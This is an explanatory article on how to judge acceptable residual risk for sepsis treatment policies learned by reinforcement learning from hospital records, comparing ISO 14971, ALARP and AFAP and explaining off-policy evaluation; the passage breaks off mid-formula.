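# Acceptable residual risk for treatment policies learned from patient records

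## What is a learned treatment policy, and what is its residual risk?

A learned treatment policy is a rule that an algorithm derives from data, usually hospital records, to recommend a treatment for a patient's current condition. The algorithm usually comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose outcome is known only later. Much of the work concerns sepsis, but researchers have also derived policies for ventilator settings and blood-sugar targets. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) derived one for diuretics, drugs that make the body shed excess fluid, in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Some patients will come to harm under any such policy, even with every safeguard in place. The risk of that harm is the policy's residual risk, and someone has to decide how much of it to accept before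 the policy is used to treat patients.

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) likens a policy to a clinical protocol, which is a set of written instructions for what staff should do when, for example, blood pressure stays low. Experts write a protocol from trials and experience, and it has to be short enough to follow. An algorithm derives a learned policy from what happened to thousands of earlier patients, and the policy can distinguish far more combinations of measurements than a protocol could list.

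### Sepsis and its treatment

WHO defines sepsis as a life-threatening condition in which the immune system's extreme response to an infection causes organ dysfunction. Sepsis can progress to septic shock, which a patient has under *Sepsis-3*, the current set of clinical definitions, if, despite adequate fluid, they need drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more and have a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L (*Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*). Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure over a heartbeat, and lactate rises when tissues get too little blood or oxygen. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020).

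Besides treating the infection, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume, and the vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine and vasopressin, raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Excess fluid seeps into the tissues and can later impair the organs, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes how each intervention also changes the conditions for the next decision, with consequences that appear only as the illness unfolds.

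How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, remains uncertain. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rate the certainty of the evidence behind each recommendation. Certainty is high for choosing norepinephrine over dopamine, an older alternative, and moderate for a first pressure target of 65 mmHg. It is low for an opening dose of at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and very low for giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if low pressure persists. After the opening dose, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on circumstances such as heart failure. The evidence is therefore stronger on which drug to use than on how much fluid to give with it. This gap makes a learned policy attractive but also hard to check, because there are no known correct doses to compare it with.

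### One patient, four decisions

Take an invented patient, a 70-kilogram woman with pneumonia and low blood pressure. Most sepsis studies cut the record into four-hour steps, which for her might look like this:

| Hour | State (a few of its measurements) | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressure 56, lactate 4.2, no extra oxygen | 2,100 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4 | Pressure 60, lactate 3.4, needs some oxygen | 300 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min | 0 |
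| 8 | Pressure 67, lactate 2.3, oxygen need unchanged | No fluid, norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min | 0 |
| 12 | Pressure 71, lactate 1.6, needs less oxygen | Neither | 100, because she survives |

The *state* is the summary of the patient's condition at each step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a neural network to compress 38 measurements and background facts, together with her earlier course, into the state. Simpler designs keep only the latest readings. They rely on the Markov assumption, that what happens next depends only on the present state and the treatment. A rising pressure of 65 then looks the same as a falling one unless the designer has added the trend. Such choices can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements, learned a policy,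 and then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The *action* is the treatment. Sun and Tang, like most others, allow five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 pairs. The fluid levels for each four-hour step are none, under 500 mL, 500 mL to 1 litre, 1 to 2 litres, and 2 litres or more. The vasopressor levels run from none to 0.45 µg/kg/min or more. Her first treatment falls in the top fluid level, within which the policy cannot distinguish 2 litres from 4.

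The *reward* is a number the algorithm receives that measures how well treatment went. Sun and Tang give 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no rewards before that outcome. A designer could add small rewards for improved blood pressure to give the algorithm earlier feedback, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that such short-term goals may correlate poorly with survival.

The *policy* is the rule that turns state into action. Its value is the average total reward of patients treated under it:

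V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Sun and Tang set it to 0.99 for learning and 1 for evaluation. With their reward and γ at 1, the value is the percentage of patients who survive.

Since the reward arrives only at the end, the algorithm needs some way to credit the earlier doses. A common method estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best-rated treatments from then on. It follows the relation

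Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the states s′ that can come next. Suppose patients in her hour-12 state earn 95 on average under the best available treatment. An hour-8 treatment that always led there would have a Q of 0 + 0.99 × 95, or about 94. Repeating the calculation carries credit back to hour 0, and the finished policy picks the highest-rated treatment in each state.

### Learning from records

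A program learning a game can make a bad move, lose, and play again. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) identifies the lack of this exploration as the key difference when an algorithm learns from patient records. These records are retrospective data in which clinicians chose every treatment, and the pattern of their choices is called the behaviour policy. If no one ever withheld vasopressors from a patient in deep shock, the data contain no outcome for doing so.

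The algorithm estimates a value even for treatment choices that rarely appear in the records. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ failure scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. In an invented example, half of 200 treated patients die and the only two untreated patients survive. Raw averages would then show 100% survival without treatment and 50% with it. Sun and Tang guard against this error by excluding treatments that clinicians would have chosen with less than a set probability. This keeps the policy close to familiar practice but does not remove all of its risk.

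The second problem is confounding, the distortion that arises when something missing from the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so an analysis that ignores severity makes the treatment look deadly. Adjusting for severity helps only to the extent that the data capture it. Habli and colleagues describe how software unaware of fluid losses missing from the electronic record might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examined a policy for starting vasopressin and found no data on antibiotics or on whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. No statistical test can confirm that the data include every such influence, so clinicians have to judge that from what they know of the disease.

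Most sepsis studies use one family of public databases, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) contains records of more than 40,000 critical-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012, with vital signs about every hour. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Researchers get access after taking a course in protecting human subjects and signing a data agreement, and this openness explains much of the databases' popularity.

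MIMIC contains data from routine care as staff recorded it. Its curators deliberately left MIMIC-IV, the newer version, uncleaned, and they warn of implausible values. Each research team selects its own patients. Gottesman and colleagues kept 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, while *medR* (2026) uses 7,501 from MIMIC-IV, with the same grid of 25 dose pairs. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and cover overlapping years, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a policy would suit patients elsewhere.

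### Hazard, harm and residual risk

The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on risk management for medical devices, including software (ISO, 2019). *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* exposes someone to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

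The woman with pneumonia needs oxygen at hour 4, perhaps because fluid has begun to collect in her lungs. If the policy now recommends 2 more litres of fluid, the excess fluid is the hazard, and she is in a hazardous situation once a nurse hangs the bag. The harm would be her breathing failing. It may not happen, because she may tolerate the fluid or the doctor may ignore the advice. A hazardous recommendation, meaning one that meets a predefined description of a dangerous treatment decision, is therefore several steps away from an injury.

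*Risk control* covers the measures that reduce risk or keep it within set levels. Here the hospital might block any recommendation above 1 litre for a patient on oxygen. Suppose 50 patients in 10,000 would suffer respiratory failure from excess fluid without the block, and 10 would with it. Those 10 are part of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The residual risk also includes any patients the block itself injures, such as someone on oxygen who is also bleeding and needs more than 1 litre. ISO expects manufacturers to assess the risks their own controls create.

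A *risk threshold* is a stated limit above which residual risk is not acceptable. ISO requires every manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptability but does not specify a level. Principles such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") guide how far to reduce a risk, but, like a threshold, they can be applied only after someone defines what is being counted.

### Three quantities a threshold can refer to

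People who call a treatment policy "safe enough" may have any of three measurements in mind.

One measure of residual risk is the rate of hazardous recommendations. A team can easily count these by running the policy on old records, without treating anyone. The rate doesn't measure how often the recommendations would lead to injury. It also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per recommendation or per patient. If a policy issues 20 recommendations per patient and 0.2% of them are hazardous, it will issue 400 hazardous recommendations for 10,000 patients. If each goes to a different patient, 4% of patients receive one.

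Residual risk can also mean the difference in outcomes between the policy and usual care, which is what patients would receive without it. This comparison is essential in sepsis because many patients die whatever treatment they receive. In the MIMIC-III cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, mortality was 21%. A death rate of 19% under a learned policy would be welcome if the rate under usual care were 21%, but alarming if it were 15%.

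The remaining one is the uncertainty of that difference. A randomised trial gives an estimate with a margin of error, and so does off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced under one policy to estimate how patients would fare under another. If the margin is wide, the policy could seriously harm patients even though the estimate is favourable.

Four invented policies show how these can differ. Mortality under usual care is 20%. The hospital sets three limits: at most 1% of recommendations may be hazardous, estimated mortality may not exceed that under usual care, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval may not exceed usual care by more than 1 percentage point. The trials of policies A, B and D have 10,000 patients per arm; the trial of C has 500.

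| Policy | Hazardous recommendations | Mortality compared with usual care (percentage points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 | Meets all three limits |
| B | 3% | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 | Too many hazardous recommendations |
| C | 0.2% | −1.0 | −5.9 to +3.9 | Too uncertain |
| D | 0.2% | +2.0 | +0.9 to +3.1 | Too many deaths, and the interval reaches too high |

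Policy B makes 20 recommendations for each of its 10,000 patients, and 6,000 of these 200,000 recommendations are hazardous. If staff follow one in ten of the hazardous recommendations, and one in twenty of those followed is fatal, 30 people die as a result. The policy's other advice prevents 130 deaths, so there are still 100 fewer deaths overall. This calculation does not settle whether the net reduction justifies the 30 deaths. Policy D instead recommends slightly low doses for nearly everyone. No single dose is low enough to be classed as hazardous, so a count of hazardous recommendations includes none of them.

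Policy A looks like the one to choose, until someone separates out the patients with heart failure, whose hearts cope badly with extra fluid:

| Group under policy A | Patients | Deaths under usual care | Deaths under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1,000 | 300 | 360 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 1,700 | 1,540 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

The policy saves 160 lives in the larger group and causes 60 deaths in the smaller one. It might cause those deaths through a series of moderate fluid doses, each unremarkable, that together exceed what a weak heart can handle. The hazard count stays low, and average mortality falls.

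A trial of this size would probably detect the 6-percentage-point rise in mortality among heart-failure patients, with an interval from about 2 to 10 points. With 500 patients per arm, only about 50 in each would have heart failure, and the interval for the same rise would run from a 12-point fall in mortality to a 24-point rise. ISO allows the criteria for overall residual risk to differ from those for individual risks, so a hospital could set a separate limit for heart-failure patients. It would then need enough of them in the trial to tell whether the policy meets that limit.

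## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require, and does it fit medicine?

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the British rule for how far to reduce a risk. Whoever creates the risk must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule developed in mines, factories and nuclear power stations. Makers of medical devices sold in the European Union have a different duty, to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP), and the same safeguard can be required under one duty but not the other.

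### The case of the mine road

The Court of Appeal set out the ALARP test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article for safety professionals, describes the case as a personal-injury claim that predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which it now helps to interpret. The question was whether the Board could reasonably have made the roof and sides of a mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". He described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The mine's owner could leave out the safeguard only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

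The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still bases its guidance on this judgment. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, but ALARP requires the owner to adopt the measure unless its costs are grossly larger than its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

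Between those extremes, the test comes down to a ratio. The owner may leave out a safeguard only if

C / B > D,

where C is the safeguard's cost, B is the money value of the harm it would prevent, and D is the "disproportion factor", the point at which the imbalance becomes gross. The courts have never fixed D, and HSE has no formula for it. Some of its inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls a factor above 10 unlikely in its own example, a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the casualties by their money values and by that small probability gives an expected loss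 of about £9,300. With D at 10, the company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

HSE also counts only the owner's costs, not those of other people. It deducts any savings the safeguard brings and ignores whether a particular company can afford it. If several options pass the test, the owner must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper and nearly as safe.

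Most owners never do this arithmetic because they follow established good practice, which HSE has already accepted as ALARP. They cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid following it. When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects owners to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. This would apply to a learned treatment policy, at least for hazards that ordinary software standards do not cover.

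### Three regions of risk

The gross disproportion test has no upper limit. An owner who had taken every reasonable precaution could still be running an activity that kills a tenth of its workforce each year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore places the test inside a wider framework with three regions:

| Region | Risk of death for one person, per year | What HSE expects |
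|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Change or stop the activity, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though any reasonably practicable measure remains a duty |

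The limit for the public applies to people on whom someone else imposes a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a power station. It is ten times stricter than the limit for workers.

The upper limit on risk is based on equity, the principle that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much others gain. Below that limit, decisions depend mainly on comparing costs and benefits. HSE considered using either principle alone and found both inadequate. Equity alone tends to produce decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, while cost-benefit analysis alone would allow any level of risk if the gain were large enough.

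The numerical limits matter less in practice than their prominence suggests. HSE writes that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. HSE calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. The tolerability document for nuclear power, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now hosts, says that other industries need not have precisely the same limits. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

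### What ISO 14971 leaves to the manufacturer

ISO 14971:2019, the device standard that supplied the vocabulary of hazard and harm, requires the manufacturer's top management to write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and has no equivalent of HSE's table. Jos van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains that the policy has to reflect the applicable regulations and standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. If local law calls for ALARP or AFAP, the policy includes it. The project team then turns the policy into criteria for the particular device. These go into the risk management plan early, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the results.

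The team then estimates each risk. It can split the probability of harm into two parts,

P = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose that 100 in 10,000 patients would receive a large volume of fluid when their lungs were already wet, and that half of them would go into respiratory failure. P₁ is then 1%, P₂ is 50%, and P is 0.5%, or 50 patients in 10,000. A team can estimate P₁ partly from old records. P₂ is a question about physiology, and for many hazardous recommendations nobody has good data on it.

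If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must try to control it, and the standard ranks the options. A design that removes the hazard comes first. For a fluid policy, that could mean leaving the highest dose out of the set of actions. Protective measures, such as a block or an alarm, come second, and warnings and training come last. If the risk still fails and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis to find out whether the medical benefit outweighs the risk. If it does not, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its use (by excluding patients with heart failure, say) or abandon it.

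The manufacturer must judge the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use, as well as judging each risk separately, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The previous edition allowed manufacturers to compare the overall risk with the criteria first and consider the benefits only if it failed. According to van Vroonhoven, this left manufacturers unsure which criteria to use and whether benefits could count in the first step. The 2019 edition has a single evaluation in which benefits always count. Policy D from the earlier table could pass a review of individual hazards but would fail this evaluation, because it raised mortality overall.

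### "As far as possible" and the role of cost

The EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, which its first annex defines as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The definition does not mention money. In 2012, under the earlier directives, the European standards body CEN had already added an annex to its edition of ISO 14971 that ruled out economic considerations in decisions about how far to reduce risks.

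A manufacturer under ALARP can refuse a safeguard because it costs too much, while one under AFAP can refuse it only if it does not work, cannot be built or would take away more benefit than it adds in safety. The difference is smaller in day-to-day work. Manufacturers have to stop looking for further safeguards at some point, and van Vroonhoven suggests that they find that point in standards that describe state-of-the-art solutions. Cost probably still matters under AFAP, then, since a solution that no manufacturer could afford is unlikely to become the state of the art. Van Vroonhoven also interprets "reasonably practicable" as technically feasible in practice, leaving out the financial sacrifice that Asquith weighed against the risk. Two people discussing ALARP for a medical device may therefore mean different tests, and a manufacturer that uses the term should state whether cost counts.

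### What the machine-learning guidance adds

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). British manufacturers can also buy it as BSI's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*. The technical specification helps manufacturers use the existing ISO 14971 process and adds no requirements to it.

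Most of the new material is about what can go wrong. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from a certification and consulting organisation, highlights a table of 15 hazards with possible harms and controls. The hazards include poor data, bias, overfitting (a model that fits its training data too closely to work on new patients) and users who trust the output too much. The specification also includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to a system that acts and keeps learning without supervision. For devices already in use, it separates planned retraining from continuous learning because the two carry different risks.

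In the final draft, ISO lists management's duty to set a policy for acceptable risk, then states that machine-learning devices need no specific guidance on it. The draft does advise manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the model before developing it, so that test results cannot influence the criteria, but it distinguishes these from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model can meet its acceptance criteria for predicting survival and still recommend a fatal dose.

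NSF finds that the specification seldom sets numerical requirements for manufacturers, such as how many patients a test needs or how much drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practice change) should trigger action. NSF also notes that the specification suits models with a definable right answer. A program that looks for fractures on X-rays can be compared with what radiologists found, but there is no equivalent set of right answers for checking a sepsis policy.

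The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. It therefore covers a policy learned with older reinforcement-learning methods, but not one that uses a language model to choose treatments, as some researchers now propose for sepsis. NSF considers the boundary unclear, since language models also learn from data and some devices combine both kinds of model. ISO 14971 itself still applies to the excluded devices because it covers every medical device.

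### Why the annual limits do not fit sepsis

In Gottesman and colleagues' study, 21% of the sepsis patients died. That is 210 times HSE's annual limit for workers and 2,100 times its annual limit for the public, and the patients faced this risk over a single illness. If the limits covered every death, no sepsis treatment would meet them.

HSE's limits are meant for the risk that an activity creates, so a fairer reading would count only the deaths a policy causes, which are hard to identify. The cause of death is obvious when a mine roof falls on someone, but if a patient with pneumonia and sepsis dies of respiratory failure after 2 litres of fluid, either the fluid or the pneumonia may have killed them. Only a comparison between groups of patients can separate the two effects, and a comparison precise enough for HSE's limits is not feasible. With mortality near 20%, a trial would need about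 123 million patients per arm to measure a difference in mortality to within 1 in 10,000, and about 1.2 million per arm to measure it to within 1 in 1,000.

Treatment also differs from mining in who benefits and who bears the risk. In Edwards the mine's owner paid for the safeguard and the miner ran the risk, which is a good reason to weight the comparison in the miner's favour. In treatment, the same patient stands to gain and to lose. A lower dose of fluid may protect her lungs but reduce blood flow to her kidneys. Applying a disproportion factor of 10 to that choice would mean giving up as many as ten lives' worth of benefit to prevent one death from side effects, which no patient would want. The factor makes sense only when weighing health against money. HSE's accounting rules support this reading, because they count only costs that fall on the owner. Harm from lost treatment should therefore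 be counted as a risk, at full weight.

Rejecting a treatment policy also carries risk. A company that closes a dangerous process removes the risk to its workers, but a hospital that rejects a policy returns its patients to usual care, under which about a fifth of them die. If the policy would have prevented 100 deaths in 10,000 patients, withholding it means 100 more deaths, even though nobody will be able to identify the patients who would have lived.

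### Counting only the excess over usual care

A defender of ALARP can answer much of this by applying it to the excess risk, meaning the policy's mortality minus mortality under usual care. This is similar to HSE's own method, which measures both the risk and the sacrifice from the present situation. For a hospital considering a new policy, that situation is usual care. The comparison then excludes deaths that would have happened anyway, and it no longer treats rejecting the policy as free of risk. ISO 14971 allows this approach, since the manufacturer can express probability per procedure or across a population instead of per year.

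The reply supports the duty to add safeguards better than it supports the limits. Policy B from the earlier table causes 30 deaths through hazardous recommendations, but it would pass any limit on deaths in excess of usual care because it results in 100 fewer deaths overall. ALARP would still require the manufacturer to take reasonably practicable measures, because that duty applies in every region, including the lowest. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. A filter that prevented all 30 deaths without blocking useful advice would therefore be worth about £68 million. The manufacturer would have to add it at any price up to that, and probably well beyond, even though the policy already beats usual care.

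HSE assesses risk for "hypothetical persons", invented individuals who represent the groups exposed. For policy A, one would be a patient with heart failure, whose risk of death rose by 6 percentage points. The principle behind HSE's upper limit supports a separate limit for her group, because other patients' gains do not justify imposing that much extra risk on her.

The principle does not set an acceptable excess risk for patients. HSE's limits come from decades of negotiation over industrial work, and nothing makes 1 in 1,000 the right excess for a septic patient. Scaling the limits to patients' baseline risk is hard to defend, because it would let a policy kill more people the sicker its patients were, and HSE does not propose it. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so its limit for workers is a tenth of the background risk and its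 limit for the public is a hundredth. The same fractions of a 20% mortality would be 2 percentage points, which large trials can at least measure, and 0.2 points.

### One safeguard under both tests

Suppose a manufacturer sells a sepsis policy that treats 10,000 patients a year. The software already blocks recommendations above 1 litre of fluid for patients on oxygen, but the manufacturer's best estimate is that excess fluid still kills 5 of the 10,000. Suppose also that a sensor worn on the chest could detect fluid in the lungs and stop the policy from recommending more. It would cost £3,000 per patient, or £30 million a year, and prevent 30% of those deaths, or 1.5 a year. However, its false alarms would delay fluid for some patients who need it, and 0.5 a year would die as a result.

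When a safeguard shifts the same hazard onto other people, HSE counts the added harm against the benefit, but the owner must separately control any different hazard the safeguard creates. It seems reasonable to treat giving too much or too little fluid as one hazard, in which case the sensor prevents 1 death a year on balance.

At HSE's value for a fatal injury, the benefit is £2.26 million, and the cost is 13 times as large. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the manufacturer would have to spend at most £22.6 million, so under ALARP it may leave the sensor out. With a factor of 2, the maximum falls to £4.5 million. The value of a death is also open to dispute, because HSE's figure describes injuries at work and includes lost output, and HSE advises users to consider whether its categories suit their case. A lower value for elderly patients would make the sensor even harder to justify.

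Under AFAP, the manufacturer must add the sensor, whatever its price, because it is feasible and saves more patients than it harms. The manufacturer's best argument against adding it would be that such sensors are not part of the state of the art.

Whether this rule helps patients depends on how the manufacturer responds. If the policy prevents 100 deaths a year compared with usual care, but the sensor makes it too expensive to sell, a rule intended to save one more life leads to 100 more deaths a year than selling the policy without the sensor. ALARP offers some protection against this outcome because it allows companies to weigh cost, though a company's own inability to pay is no excuse under ALARP either.

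Suppose the number of deaths in the example is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 to 10, instead of a known 5. That range would be normal for a rare harm estimated from hospital records. The sensor still prevents 30% of the deaths, and its false alarms still cause 0.5 deaths.

| Deaths from excess fluid, per 10,000 patients | Net deaths the sensor prevents | Cost divided by benefit | ALARP, factor of 10 | AFAP |
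|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | No benefit | Must leave it out | Must leave it out |
| 5 | 1.0 | 13 | May leave it out | Must add it |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | Must add it | Must add it |

The ALARP verdict changes at about 6 deaths in 10,000, which is close to the best estimate. HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analysis already uses the extreme value, HSE does not accept a ratio as a compelling reason to omit a safeguard if it exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty. The sensor's ratio of 13 is only 1.3 times the disproportion factor of 10, so the manufacturer could not rely on it. Because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, wider uncertainty makes it harder to justify omitting a safeguard.

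The AFAP verdict holds over more of the range because any benefit is enough, whatever its size. It changes at about 1.7 deaths in 10,000, below which the sensor's false alarms kill more patients than its warnings save. HSE's preference for caution doesn't help there either. In a factory, it is usually safe to add a guard to a machine when in doubt, because the guard rarely injures more people than the machine would. But a safeguard that withholds treatment can also do harm, and the manufacturer has to know whether that harm is larger than the harm it prevents.

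HSE's limits are the hardest to apply. If each patient is treated under the policy once a year, the low end of the range, 1 death in 10,000, equals the limit for the public, and the high end, 10 in 10,000, equals the limit for workers. No trial could narrow this range by comparing total mortality, because it would need millions of patients. Someone would have to review each death and judge whether fluid had caused it.

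## How far can a policy's harm be estimated from past patient records?

Before a trial, a manufacturer has only the records of patients whose treatment clinicians chose themselves. Off-policy evaluation can use these records to roughly estimate average mortality under the learned policy, if the policy stays close to what clinicians did and the records include whatever influenced their choices. For a severe harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, even a large hospital's records usually contain too little information to check whether the policy meets a risk threshold.

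### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling gives each patient a weight that depends on how likely the policy was to choose the treatment they received. Suppose clinicians gave a high dose to 80 of 100 similar patients, of whom 60 survived, and a low dose to the other 20, of whom 18 survived. For a policy that always recommends the low dose, each of those 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the other 80 get 0. The estimated survival under the policy is 5 × 18 / 100, or 90%.

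With several decisions, the weight becomes a product. Under a learned policy π, the probability of a patient's whole history is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and P is the probability of the patient's next state. The same history has a different probability under the behaviour policy μ, but only because μ replaces π. The patient's response to a dose doesn't depend on who chose it, so dividing one probability by the other cancels every term except the treatment choices:

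w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / μ(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The estimated value is the average of w × R over all N patients, where R is a patient's total reward. This calculation doesn't require a model of how the body responds to fluid.

This average is right in the long run but can be absurd in any one dataset. If a single survivor among 100 patients has a weight of 500, the estimated survival is at least 500%. Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The usual remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

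V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate can't fall outside the range of the observed outcomes. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) warns that the estimate's variance is often still unacceptably high.

### How few patients follow the policy throughout

Most learned policies are deterministic, recommending exactly one treatment in each state. If a clinician departs from the recommendation even once, the product of that patient's importance ratios becomes zero and the patient drops out of the estimate. Suppose 17,000 patients each have 18 four-hourly decisions (three days of care), and clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time at each decision, independently of the other decisions. The expected number of patients left in the estimate is 17,000 × 0.8¹⁸, or about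 306. At 50% agreement, it is less than one.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match at all 18 | Margin of error for mortality (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,753 | ±1.0 |
| 90% | 2,552 | ±1.6 |
| 80% | 306 | ±4.5 |
| 70% | 28 | ±15 |
| 50% | 0.06 | No estimate |

The margins assume 20% mortality and equal weights. Real weights are unequal, which makes the estimate less precise than a count of matching patients suggests. The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted data do, and the usual formula is

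ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.2.

Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with any weight at all, which is a simpler and more lenient measure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had any weight under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole dataset, because a short stay gives the policy and the clinicians fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. A policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to beat every alternative, since the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

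The effective sample can be small even when there are few decisions per patient. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for preventing clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, each of whom had only two decisions. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data. Clinicians gave the most common treatment to 35 patients for every one given the rarest.

Some researchers set a minimum effective sample size for the policies they consider. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) uses 200 for sepsis policies. This excludes the least reliable estimates, but at 20% mortality, 200 patients still leave a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points either way, which is larger than most plausible benefits.

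Changing the policy is a better way to raise the number. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to clinicians' practice and offering several treatments per state, each with its own probability, so that more patients' recorded treatment matches the policy. But a policy that resembles usual care has less room to improve on it. And an estimate for a policy with several options assumes that treatment follows the stated probabilities, whereas a doctor given a list of options will choose by judgment.

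### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need complete matches. It estimates the quantity Q(s, a) from the learning stage, except that the next treatment is the one the policy would choose and not the best-rated one:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

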